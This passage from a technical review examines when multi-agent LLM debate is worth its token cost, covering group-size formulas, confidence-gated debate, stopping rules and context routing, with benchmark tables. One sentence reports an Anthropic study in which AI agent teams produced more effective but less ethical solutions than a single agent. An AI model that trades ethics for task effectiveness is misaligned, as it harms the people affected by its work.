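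That striking result is only one of six comparisons, and the others were mixed. On GSM-Hard, the same model's careful answer scored 43.5%, far below the debate's 58.8%. When told to check its work, Ministral-3-8B scored 18.7% on GSM-Hard, worse than its ordinary single answer, but 70.0% on MMLU-Hard, higher than with any other method. The careful single agent beat the debate in four of the six comparisons. Both the prompt and the allowance differed, and the agents all stopped long before the limit, so the prompt's wording may have mattered more than the allowance.

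Debate did help in two smaller tests. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after a debate, 87% after revising alone and 85% with one agent. The debate used 21,472 tokens per question, compared with 1,473 for the single agent. On GSM-Hard, a team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62% with debate and 50% without it, while teams made up of only one of these models scored below 50%. On MMLU-Hard, the same mixed team did worse with debate than without it. Each of these results comes from only about a hundred questions, so Qwen3-8B's gain from debating rather than revising alone was about three questions.

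### When reading takes room from reasoning

Debate costs more than tokens if an agent has one limit for everything it reads and writes. Each message from a peer then leaves less room to work out an answer. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, turn this trade-off into a formula for the best size of a group. If W is the limit, q the length of the question, c a small overhead, m the length of a peer's message and n the number of agents, then each agent has

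g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for its own reasoning.

To find out what that room is worth, the researchers cap a single agent at various lengths and record its accuracy. The results form an S-shaped curve. Accuracy is near zero when a solution doesn't fit, rises steeply around the usual length of a solution and then levels off. They fit it with

accuracy = p × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ),

where p is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which the agent reaches half of p, and κ sets how steep the rise is. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school word problems, p is 87.4%, g₀ is 256 tokens and κ is 6.9.

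The group then votes, and two numbers determine how well that works. One is the margin, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most popular wrong answer. The other is the number of effective votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), the same correction for shared mistakes as before. The best group has the highest value of

score = margin × √(effective votes).

In this example, the limit is 2,000 tokens, the question is 128 tokens, the overhead is 64 and each message is 320. The error correlation ρ for this model is about 0.36. We also assume that 40% of wrong answers are the same wrong answer, which is within the range Nguyen and colleagues measured.

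| Agents | Tokens left for reasoning | Accuracy of each agent | Effective votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,488 | 87.4% | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 1.74 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4% | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 2.05 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | 2.14 | −0.24 |

Each agent added, up to the fifth, improves the vote slightly and has almost no downside. A sixth leaves each agent with less room than a typical solution needs, and accuracy drops sharply. The score turns negative because a wrong answer now gets more votes than the right one, so voting makes the result worse.

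Agents that vote without reading one another keep all 1,808 tokens, whatever the size of the group. Debate can therefore do better only if reading peers raises the accuracy an agent could reach with unlimited tokens. In this example, a group of five needs a gain of more than 0.6 percentage points. For six agents no gain is large enough, because even an agent that would always be right with unlimited tokens would be right only 19% of the time with 208. Nguyen and colleagues measured a gain of 2 to 4 points from reading one peer for Falcon3-7B, but a loss of about the same size for Qwen2.5-7B.

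One study compared debate with a plain vote and a single agent across 980 combinations of five small models, four benchmarks, seven token limits from 1,200 to 6,500, and group sizes from two to eight. A plain vote did at least as well as debate in 93% of the combinations. The vote was significantly better in 57%, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. A single agent did at least as well as the debating group in 47%.

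Much of debate's shortfall came from groups that were too large for their token limit. Averaged over all the combinations, the vote scored 69.3%, a single agent 64.5% and debate 55.0%. With the best debate size at each limit, debate scored 67.8% and a vote among the same number of agents 69.4%. The gap between debate and voting shrank as the limit grew. On the word problems with Qwen2.5-7B, it was less than a point at 6,000 tokens and stayed within what chance could explain up to 32,000.

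The formula is practical because it needs only tests of single agents and a few unshared answers. Group sizes chosen with it scored 1.4 points below the best size in hindsight, compared with 4.1 points below for always using one agent and 26.8 for always using eight. Developers who can run many trial debates could do slightly better by testing group sizes directly.

The collapse depends on a shared limit for reading and writing. If agents have separate limits, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, reading a peer costs money but doesn't shorten the reasoning. Debate still lost there, so lack of room can't be the only cause. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate did better than voting when each agent had its own context. Nguyen and colleagues' models typically need only 137 to 478 tokens for a solution. A current model that reasons for thousands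 of tokens would run out of room at much larger limits, but predicting where would require new measurements for the formula.

Their results also complicate Tran and Kiela's case for the single agent. On two benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues let one agent reason for up to 8,192 tokens and compared it with a debating group at the same number of generated tokens. The group scored 0.2 to 9.9 points higher in all four comparisons. The single agent usually stopped after 275 to 540 tokens, well below its limit. Voting without discussion gave the same advantage as debate. For short problems like these, extra tokens seem best used for more separate attempts.

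### Dividing the work

Members of a team can work on separate parts of a task and hand in their results without discussing anything, and the costs and benefits are then quite different.

Suppose a task requires reading ten documents of 5,000 tokens each. A single agent that opens them one at a time has to reread the earlier ones at every step, because each call resends the whole history. It reads

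5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 275,000 tokens.

If ten agents read one document each and send a 300-token summary to a lead agent, the team reads 53,000 tokens, plus the instructions. It can also finish sooner, since the ten can work at the same time. (Discounts for stored input reduce the difference in money.)

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent plans the research and creates other agents to search for information in parallel. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Rahul Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that a helper agent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the lead agent's context, where every token competes for attention, and less for the time it saves. He bases this on a single incident and calls the work exploratory, but his argument fits the dilution seen in long discussions.

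Dividing a task among agents fails when its parts depend on one another. If a sentence in one agent's document matters only because of something in another's, the first agent may leave it out of its summary. The lead agent then decides without a fact that the team had. In planning, each step may depend on the result of the one before, so little of the work can be divided.

Average results for teams are a poor guide to how a team will perform on a particular task. Kim and colleagues compared several team structures on interactive tasks and, in Fu and colleagues' summary, argue that a team is worthwhile only when the benefit of coordination exceeds the overhead of communication. AI Native Landscape, a site that summarises research for companies buying AI systems, reports an average effect of −3.5% from using a team, with individual results ranging from +80.9% for financial analysis to −70%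 for planning and scheduling. The difference may arise because an analyst can examine revenue, costs and competitors separately, while one wrong step can make a schedule useless.

BenchAgent's results on GAIA support the same conclusion. With GPT-4.1, Jarvis, which splits up the task, scored nine points higher than the single agent and used fewer tokens, while LLM-Debate and ChatEval stayed within a point of the single agent. But Jarvis trailed badly on the ten other benchmarks, where many questions are too short to divide. Even on GAIA, ChatEval solved 18 tasks that Jarvis missed, while Jarvis solved 33 that ChatEval missed, so ChatEval's far more expensive discussions had some value.

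Writing one product is harder for teams because the parts look separate but have to fit together. Walden Yan of Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, warned in 2025 that agents writing code in parallel make conflicting choices about style and how to handle unusual cases. Yan (2026) says in *Multi-Agents* that groups of parallel writers still see little real use. In the teams that Cognition now runs successfully, several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes.

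Accuracy per token also doesn't measure how a team gets its results. In a study on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic set up an AI consultancy and an AI software team whose agents had different roles. The teams' solutions were more effective than a single agent's but less ethical. A benchmark that scores only effectiveness would rank the teams higher.

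## Deciding whether to discuss and when to stop

Most debates don't change whether the answer is right. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared one agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash with a three-agent debate on six sets of questions. In 67% to 92% of cases, depending on the set, the debate left a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong. If a system could predict which wrong answers a debate would correct, it could skip all the other debates.

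### What selective debate costs

Suppose that a first answer uses 1,000 tokens and a debate uses 12,000. If a share s of the questions goes to debate, the average cost is

1,000 + 12,000 × s tokens per question.

If a first answer uses 1,000 tokens and a debate uses another 12,000, debating 20% of questions uses an average of 3,400 tokens per question, 72% less than debating all of them. The saving disappears when the share of questions debated, s, reaches 11/12, or about 92%, because 1,000 + 12,000 × s then equals 12,000. Above that share, skipping the first answer and debating every question uses fewer tokens.

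This break-even point assumes that the debate starts from scratch. If the debate reuses the first answer, those 1,000 tokens are part of the debate's total, and selective debate can never use more tokens than debating everything. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* counts tokens this way.

A five-agent vote uses 5,000 tokens for its five separate answers, so selective debate uses fewer tokens than the vote only if less than a third of the questions go to debate.

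### Testing confidence in the first answer

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes DOWN, a system that uses the model's own confidence to decide whether agents should debate. One agent answers first, and software computes a confidence score by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If a developer can't see those probabilities, the agent states its confidence as a number instead. If the score is above a threshold, the answer is final. Otherwise two more agents answer, and each of the three revises its answer after reading the other two answers and their confidence scores. A majority vote or a judge then picks the final answer.

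A question that skips the debate takes one call to a model, and a question that goes to debate takes six with voting. The share of questions debated is therefore (average calls − 1)/5. These are the results with voting on MUSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems such as murder mysteries:

| Model | One agent, % correct | Always debate | DOWN | Average calls | Share debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
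| Llama-3.1 8B | 42.95 | 44.56 | 45.51 | 1.50 | 10% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.06 | 48.54 | 53.71 | 1.48 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.75 | 57.32 | 57.09 | 1.80 | 16% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 56.33 | 57.28 | 57.80 | 1.02 | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 57.80 | 58.69 | 59.39 | 1.28 | 6% |

DOWN scored higher than full debate with four of the five models and used less than a third as many calls. On StrategyQA, it scored higher with three models and lower with two.

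The savings in calls are much better established than the gains in accuracy, and debate can't explain all of these gains. Llama-3.3 70B used debate on about three of the 756 questions, yet it got about 11 more right than the single agent did. The rest of the gain perhaps comes from a difference in how the prompts asked for the first answer. When Eo and colleagues switched off parts of the system with Llama-3.1 8B on StrategyQA, a single answer and a full debate both scored 70.74%. Selective debate scored 71.18%, which is one more right answer out of 229.

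Averaging token probabilities over the whole reply can also hide uncertainty about the answer. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that decides the answer has 0.4, the average is still 0.987. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* instead uses the least certain token in the final answer. If that token is too uncertain, a leading agent consults other agents one at a time and stops once its answer is certain enough. On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% this way with about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote over seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. With GPT-4.1-mini, all the methods, including a single agent, scored between 73.0% and 74.2%.

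### Looking for hesitation in the wording

Fan and colleagues' system, iMAD, looks for signs of doubt in what the agent writes. In a single reply, the agent explains its answer, has to argue for a plausible alternative, then chooses between the two and states its confidence in each.

Software then extracts 41 features from the question and the reply, including readability scores, counts of nouns and verbs, the type of question, and words that signal hedging or contrast. A small neural network uses these features and the agent's stated confidence to compute a score between 0 and 1. The question goes to debate if the score is below 0.7.

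Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets that they didn't use for testing, one of medical research questions and one of questions about images. The training penalised a high score for a wrong answer more heavily than a low score for a right one. The network needs to recognise mistakes that a debate would correct, but the training labels recorded only whether the first answer was right.

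| Questions | One agent, % correct | Always debate | iMAD | Tokens, always debate | Tokens, iMAD | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 76.6 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 4,034 | 1,300 | 68% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 86.8 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 3,348 | 1,010 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.3 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 3,446 | 1,025 | 70% |
| Images and outside knowledge (OKVQA) | 88.3 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 7,803 | 2,601 | 67% |
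| Everyday images (VQA-v2) | 77.5 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 8,796 | 3,489 | 60% |
| School science (ScienceQA) | 86.0 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 6,777 | 2,893 | 57% |

The study reports that iMAD used up to 92% fewer tokens and improved accuracy by up to 13.5 percentage points. The 92% saving comes from the medical questions and is relative to GroupDebate, a five-agent system that used 16,832 tokens per question. Compared with ordinary three-agent debate, iMAD saved 57% to 70%. The 13.5-point gain was over a single agent in mathematics. On the other five sets, iMAD gained 2.0 to 5.4 points over a single agent and stayed within 1.4 points of full debate.

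The mathematics result also looks odd because Fan and colleagues' single agent scored 71.3%, while the same model scored 95.6% on the same benchmark in *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Fan and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, but Liu and colleagues allowed 2,048. If the shorter limit cut off some of the single agent's solutions, part of the 13.5-point gain may come from finishing them.

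### When a wrong answer sounds confident

The cost formula doesn't measure whether the right questions go to debate. Suppose one agent answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a debate corrects half of the wrong answers it receives and spoils 5% of the correct ones. Two tests each send 200 questions to debate. The first test catches most of the errors, while the second misses them because the agent sounds as confident when it's wrong as when it's right.

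| | Wrong answers debated | Right answers debated | Corrected | Spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always debate | 200 | 800 | 100 | 40 | 860 |
| Test that detects errors | 120 | 80 | 60 | 4 | 856 |
| Test that confident errors pass | 40 | 160 | 20 | 8 | 812 |

Both tests use 3,400 tokens per question, so comparing their token counts doesn't reveal that the second does no better than choosing questions at random.

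Confidence scores help predict whether an answer is right, but they are imperfect. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, answers were right 85.5% of the time when their least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 0.5. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often received high confidence scores, sometimes higher than those of right answers.

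Eo and colleagues don't report how many corrections DOWN missed by skipping debate. They report that 60% to 87% of the changed answers were corrections when all the agents ran on the same model, but that figure excludes answers that skipped debate, since those never change. With Llama-3.3 70B on MUSR, 42% of the final answers were wrong and 0.4% of the questions went to debate, so nearly every wrong answer had skipped it. Debating every question wouldn't have raised the total score, though, since full debate scored slightly lower.

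Fan and colleagues measured missed corrections by running both the single agent and the debate on every question. iMAD skipped a debate that would have corrected the answer on 2.2% to 4.9% of all questions, depending on the dataset. Because debate can correct few errors, these misses are a much larger share of the correctable ones. iMAD missed 15% of correctable errors in mathematics, 28% in school science, 40% in medicine and about half on the other three sets. Fan and colleagues suggest that wrong answers to short factual questions sound fluent and contain few signs of hesitation.

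iMAD still matches full debate because skipping also prevents harm. On the medical questions, it missed corrections on 4.8% of questions but also avoided debates that would have spoiled a right answer on 4.9%. The two nearly cancel out. This is a good trade if all errors matter equally. In a setting where a confident wrong answer is especially costly, a developer might prefer to pay for more debates.

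### Asking a second model

A system can check whether a different model gives the same answer, instead of asking one agent how sure it is. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, one agent runs on Llama-3.1-70B and another on Qwen2.5-32B. They answer separately, and if they agree, the system stops.

If they disagree, they read each other's reasoning and answer again, for up to three rounds. The instructions tell each agent to change its answer only if it finds a specific error in its own reasoning. After each round, software compares the new answers with the previous ones:

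- If the agents agree, the debate ends with that answer.
- If they have swapped answers, so that A and B become B and A, the software counts a swap. Two swaps in a row end the debate.
- If both have kept their answers and still disagree, it counts a deadlock. Two deadlocks in a row also end the debate.

A debate that ends without agreement goes to five other agents. Two solve the problem from scratch, three review a summary of the debate, and all five vote. If the two who solved it from scratch agree, each of their votes counts a third more, but three unanimous reviewers still outvote them.

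In one published example, two agents had to work out the age of a phone. One said 12 years and the other correctly said 8. Each then said it agreed with the other, so they had only swapped answers, and they still disagreed after the next round. The system then called a vote among five new agents, and four chose 8.

The rule distinguishes a group that has finished from one that is stuck, which Cho and colleagues' threshold on repetition can't do. It also cut the average number of tokens per question in academic subjects from 2,753 to 1,977, with about the same accuracy (86.30% with the rule and 86.02% without it). On graduate-level science, it cut tokens by 11%.

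Over six benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' system averaged 82.46% with 2,137 tokens per question. DOWN, using the same two models, averaged 80.09% with 2,638 tokens. Three-agent debates among copies of one model scored 77.74% with Llama and 78.98% with Qwen, using about three times as many tokens as Liu and colleagues' system. A vote over three answers from Qwen used the fewest tokens, 1,376, but scored 78.11%.

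### When early agreement is a shared mistake

Two models can also agree on a wrong answer. Here is where Liu and colleagues' system settled the questions in academic subjects:

| Stage | Share of questions | % correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the first answers | 80.12% | 92.16 | 980 |
| Two-agent debate | 14.31% | 64.29 | 5,695 |
| Vote by five more agents | 5.57% | 62.20 | 6,736 |

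Of the answers accepted immediately, 7.84% were wrong. These wrong answers covered about 6.3% of all questions, or roughly 93 of the 1,474, and made up nearly half of the system's errors. A test based on disagreement can't catch them because the agents agreed on those answers.

More discussion might not have caught those errors either. When Liu and colleagues made the agents continue after they agreed, token use doubled, but accuracy rose only from 86.30% to 86.36%, which is one more right answer. New mistakes may have offset some corrections. On the science questions, continuing lowered the score from 54.04% to 51.52%, a loss of five questions out of 198.

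Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate can beat a vote, but their proof assumes that at least one agent starts from correct reasoning. That assumption fails when both agents make the same mistake.

Agents that run on different models share fewer mistakes. When both agents ran on the same model, the system's score in academic subjects fell from 86.30% to 82.77%. But different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether an answer is correct. The best panel of three judges scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

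Liu and colleagues report that 12.57% of answers in academic subjects were wrong both before and after their procedure, but they don't separate the errors that a longer debate could have corrected from those it couldn't. The agents' first agreement can't result from withheld dissent, since each agent answers before reading the others' responses, but agreement later in a debate might.

### Detecting that opinions have settled

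Hu and colleagues let the debate begin and watch for the point at which it stops changing the results. Seven copies of a model act as judges, deciding for example which of two answers is better, and debate for up to ten rounds. The method works on a whole set of questions at once:

1. After each round, software counts how many of the seven judges are right on each question.
2. It fits a curve to these counts, made of two Beta-Binomial distributions. A Beta-Binomial distribution describes the number of right judges when the chance of being right varies from question to question. Two of them can fit a spread with a peak at each end.
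3. It compares the new curve with the previous round's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose that judges are right less than half the time on 30% of questions after one round, and on 33% after the next. The gap at that point is 0.03.
4. The debate ends when the largest gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, this rule stopped the debates after two to eight rounds. Accuracy was never more than 1.03 points below that of the full ten rounds, and was usually within about half a point of it.

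Settled results aren't necessarily good ones. On one of Hu and colleagues' datasets, by the second round either all seven judges or none of them tended to be right. On BIG-Bench questions about sport, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% with a vote before any debate and 74.0% after ten rounds. The rule stopped at round seven, when accuracy was 73.7%. It correctly detected that more talk would change little, but by then the damage was done. (Debate did score higher than the vote in 15 of the 22 combinations.)

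The statistic also tracks the group's results rather than individual opinions, so corrections and new mistakes can cancel out. More importantly, the method requires knowing which judges are right. A developer could use it on practice questions to choose a number of rounds, but couldn't apply it as published to new questions without an answer key. The study reports only the net loss compared with ten rounds, so it doesn't show how many individual corrections the early stop missed.

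When to stop a discussion may matter less than whether to hold one. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compared stopping at a majority, at unanimity, and according to how divided the agents' positions are. For groups of the same size, the three rules' scores differed by at most 0.6 points. A single agent generated less than half as many tokens as any group. It scored about three points higher on questions about contracts, but up to 1.8 points lower on academic subjects.

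### Do the settings carry over to new tasks?

DOWN's threshold comes from a formula that rewards both accuracy and skipped debates, so choosing it requires questions with known answers. Eo and colleagues tested moving it by 0.1 in either direction, using Llama-3.1 8B on StrategyQA. Lowering it cut the average number of calls from 2.53 to 1.20 and accuracy from 71.18% to 69.87%. Raising it increased calls to 3.53 and accuracy to 71.62%. The number of calls is evidently far more sensitive to the threshold than accuracy is.

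Other researchers' tests suggest that DOWN doesn't transfer reliably. Fan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 on all six datasets, and DOWN scored below full debate on every one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DOWN combining Llama and Qwen did better than either model alone. With GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x22B, its six scores average 69.9%, below both GPT-4o-mini (74.8%) and Mixtral (76.1%) working alone. The paper's printed average of 75.73% doesn't match those scores. The threshold may not be the only cause of DOWN's weak results.

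iMAD has better evidence of carrying over to new tasks, because Fan and colleagues kept the same network and threshold for six datasets that it hadn't seen in training. The share of correctable errors it missed still ranged from 15% to 53%, so a developer can't assume that it will catch most of them on a new task. The main results also all come from one model.

Liu and colleagues' rule has no confidence threshold to adjust, only the limit of two swaps or two deadlocks. It also worked with two other pairs of models, averaging about 82% and 87%. But how informative agreement is depends on the models and the questions, and the software must detect whether two answers are the same, which is hard with long texts.

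Hu and colleagues found that a cutoff of 0.05 worked across all their datasets, but the number of rounds it produced varied. Gemini 2.0 Flash needed four rounds on one dataset and eight on another.

In the clearest test of whether a stopping signal carries over, *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), three newer models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) debated while a judge model scored their agreement from 0 to 1 after each round. Morandi used forty practice questions per task to estimate how likely each score is when the agents have usefully converged and when they haven't. The software takes the ratio of these two likelihoods for each round, multiplies the ratios together, and stops the debate when the product reaches 19 to 1 in either direction. If each round's score is three times as likely under useful convergence, the product grows from 3 to 9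 to 27, and the debate stops after the third round.

On grade-school mathematics, the debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average. They scored 97.0% with about four calls per question, while a fixed five-round debate scored 99.0% with 15. On academic multiple-choice questions, the agents agreed just as strongly when they were wrong as when they were right. Each ratio was therefore close to 1, so the evidence never built up, and 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round limit. Accuracy was about the same as with five rounds (94.2% compared with 93.8%), but the debates cost 2.1 times as much.

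That expense was avoidable because the score had already failed to separate right answers from wrong ones on the practice questions. A developer who finds this should drop the stopping rule for that task and use a vote or a short, fixed-length debate.

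## Choosing what each agent reads: pruned messages, shared records and routing by stage

Skipping a debate saves more tokens than trimming it, but when a job needs several agents from start to finish, a developer can still limit what each one reads. MetaGPT, a 2023 system for writing software, did this by having agents exchange documents instead of chatting. *Cut the Crap* describes how a user's request goes to a "product manager", whose work passes to an architect, an engineer and a quality tester. Each agent publishes a structured document, such as a list of requirements or a design, and subscribes to the kinds its role needs. These documents are shared, like Cochain's knowledge base, but the agents write them during the task.

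On a set of short programming problems, MetaGPT solved 85.9%, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4 alone. This comparison doesn't show what the subscriptions contribute, because MetaGPT also divides the work among roles.

A blackboard is a looser arrangement in which agents post results to a shared workspace and read what others have posted. The idea is older than language models. Posting takes few tokens, but if every agent reads the whole blackboard, each new agent adds another full reading. *RCR-Router* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this on the multi-document questions of HotPotQA. Going from three agents to six raised the tokens per question from 5,100 to 10,180, while the score went from 74.6 to 74.3.

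Several newer shared-memory systems therefore control access to the workspace. Among those Liu and colleagues review, Intrinsic Memory Agents gives each role its own memory, Collaborative Memory adds permissions, and G-Memory arranges the agents' histories in layers. RCR-Router keeps the memory shared and selects which parts each agent sees.

### How RCR-Router fills an agent's context

Liu and colleagues first posted RCR-Router in August 2025, and the figures here come from a 2026 revision. After an agent replies, another agent breaks the reply into short records. Each record has a role tag, a stage tag, a timestamp and one piece of content, such as a retrieved fact or a step in a plan. If two records from the same role and stage say nearly the same thing, the software keeps only the newer one.

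Before an agent's next turn, a small neural network sets its token budget at 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096. The network learns from a reward, which on HotPotQA is

reward = answer quality − 0.05 × tokens − 0.01 × delay,

with tokens and delay rescaled so that the terms are comparable. A second network reads each record, its age, and descriptions of the agent's role and the current stage. It then gives the record a relevance score between 0 and 1.

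The software aims to choose the set of records with the highest total relevance that fits the budget. Checking every combination would be slow, so it ranks the records by relevance divided by length and works down from the top, taking each one that still fits. It then compares this set with the single most relevant record that fits the budget on its own, and keeps whichever has the higher total relevance.

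Suppose an engineer is checking whether a bridge can carry heavier trucks and has a budget of 512 tokens:

| Record | Tokens | Relevance | Relevance per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the new trucks | 200 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Load calculation | 300 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Note that the railings need paint | 50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Last year's maintenance spending | 400 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The software takes the truck weights and the load calculation, which leaves 12 tokens, too few for either of the other records. The engineer reads both because their total relevance is 1.70, compared with 0.90 for the best single record. With stage-aware routing, the network should score the spending record higher and the calculation lower when the team moves on to paying for repairs, so the same engineer would then read different records.

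A small scoring error can keep out the most relevant record. If the paint note scores 0.25 instead of 0.05, its score per 100 tokens is 0.50 and it goes in first. The truck weights go in next, leaving 262 tokens, too few for the load calculation. The engineer then reads about paint and truck weights, even though the network still gives the calculation the highest relevance score.

### What routing saved

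The main experiments used GPT-5-mini and three benchmarks. HotPotQA uses the F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as putting a clean mug on a table. WebShop is a simulated online shop that rewards agents for finding a suitable product. Teams had three agents on HotPotQA and four on the other two.

| What agents read | HotPotQA, F1 | Tokens | ALFWorld, % solved | Tokens | WebShop, reward | Tokens |
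|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 74.6 | 5,100 | 59.1 | 6,820 | 0.565 | 9,780 |
| A fixed selection for each role | 76.1 | 3,850 | 62.2 | 5,120 | 0.616 | 7,120 |
| Search results (Self-RAG) | 78.4 | 3,920 | 63.7 | 5,400 | 0.642 | 6,850 |
| Search results (beam retrieval) | 79.0 | 3,800 | 65.5 | 5,180 | 0.639 | 6,470 |
| Everything, in a debate | 80.0 | 4,060 | 60.2 | 5,950 | 0.627 | 6,580 |
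| RCR-Router's selection | 83.6 | 3,630 | 67.3 | 4,300 | 0.653 | 5,910 |

RCR-Router used 35% fewer tokens and 38% less time on average than showing every agent everything. Most of the token saving needs no learning, since the fixed selection for each role already saves about 25%. The learned router has a clearer advantage in answer quality, which held with stronger models without retraining. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the HotPotQA score rose from 78.9 when every agent saw everything to 85.1 with the router.

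The evidence that the quality comes from leaving text out is weaker. In a test with fixed budgets, agents allowed 4,096 tokens each scored 82.0 on HotPotQA, compared with 74.6 for teams that read everything, but the agents with the limit also used more tokens (5,850). The shared memory averaged only 3,200 tokens, so that limit should rarely exclude much. Part of the gain may come from the order of the records or some other difference between the set-ups.

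It is also unclear how much the learned budget helps. With a fixed budget, the HotPotQA score is 79.4, 81.2 or 83.6, depending on which of the paper's tables you read. The complete system scores 83.6, so learning the budget adds between 0 and 4.2 points. The relevance scores help more consistently. When the software ranked records only by recency, the score fell to 78.0.

### What the stage adds

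Liu and colleagues also compared ways of selecting records while keeping the agents, prompts and memory the same:

| Basis for selection | HotPotQA, F1 | ALFWorld, % solved | WebShop, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 79.2 | 64.0 | 0.624 |
| Stage only | 79.7 | 65.2 | 0.633 |
| Role only | 80.5 | 65.9 | 0.640 |
| Complete router, but with a fixed budget | 81.2 | 66.3 | 0.629 |
| Complete router | 83.6 | 67.3 | 0.653 |

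The complete router scores 3.1 points higher than the role-only version on HotPotQA, 1.4 higher on ALFWorld and 0.013 higher on WebShop. But the complete router also learns its budgets, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether the role-only version does. If the role-only version has a fixed budget, the fair comparison is with the complete router on a fixed budget. In that comparison, adding the stage raises the score by 0.7 points on HotPotQA and 0.4 on ALFWorld, and lowers the WebShop reward by 0.011. Repeated runs of the same method typically differ by about half a point on the first two benchmarks.

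So adding the stage made little detectable difference in these experiments. One likely reason is that an agent's role already indicates the stage. In the HotPotQA examples, the planner's records come from the stage of breaking up the question, the searcher's from gathering evidence, and the last agent's from writing the answer. Stage information should matter more when one agent works through several stages, as the engineer does in the bridge example.

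A second round of routing helped only when it had new records to use. On HotPotQA, a single pass scored 83.6, while extra rounds without memory updates scored 83.5 and used 50% more tokens. With updates, two rounds scored 85.0 and three scored 85.8, but three rounds used twice as many tokens as one.

### Passing on only different answers

RCR-Router requires training, but a much simpler method only filters out repeated answers. In *S²-MAD*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide debating agents into small groups. After the first answers, software extracts each agent's final answer and compares them. An agent reads only messages whose answer differs from its own and from those it has already received. If no message qualifies, the agent generates nothing that round. The groups exchange summaries in the same way, and the debate ends when the summaries agree.

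Zeng and colleagues compared this with an ordinary debate of five agents over four rounds. These are the results with GPT-4:

| Benchmark | One answer, % correct | Full debate | S²-MAD | Tokens, full debate | Tokens, S²-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 92.8 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 50,400 | 2,780 |
| Competition mathematics | 73.0 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 70,900 | 11,200 |
| Academic subjects | 83.7 | 90.8 | 88.1 | 61,700 | 4,710 |
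| Graduate-level science | 47.2 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 109,600 | 27,100 |

The saving of up to 94.5% comes from grade-school mathematics, where the agents mostly agree at the start. The abstract reports an accuracy loss below 2%, but accuracy fell by 2.7 points on academic subjects.

Much of S²-MAD's saving comes from holding almost no debate. One GPT-4 answer to a grade-school problem uses about 380 tokens, so five answers account for about 1,900 of the 2,780 tokens S²-MAD uses. A vote over five answers would be the natural comparison, but the study's voting baseline used forty.

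A test by Zeng and colleagues suggests the same. They compared whole messages by cosine similarity and tried different thresholds on competition mathematics with GPT-4o-mini. At a threshold of 0.40, nearly any two messages counted as the same, so agents read very little, and they scored 74.5% with 4,180 tokens. At 0.96, more messages got through, and the agents scored 69.0% with 18,600 tokens. The full debate scored 72.3% with 78,700 tokens.

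Zeng and colleagues also switched off parts of the system, using GPT-3.5 on grade-school problems:

| Version | % correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full debate | 85.4 | 18,000 |
| S²-MAD | 85.6 | 4,730 |
| Without the filter for repeated answers | 87.6 | 13,400 |
| Without skipped rounds | 80.8 | 9,450 |

Removing the filter raised accuracy by two points and nearly tripled the tokens. The accuracy gain is small enough that chance could explain some of it, but the filter plausibly does reduce accuracy, because two agents with the same answer may have reached it in different ways. The filter discards the second explanation, which could have been the more convincing one. It also hides how many agents agree. If three agents answer A and one answers B, the agent that answered B reads only one argument for A. That protects it from pressure to conform, but also withholds some evidence if the other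 three worked independently.

A filter based on answers would fail on the earlier choice between two suppliers. Because all three agents had answered A, S²-MAD would end the discussion before anyone mentioned the private facts that favour B.

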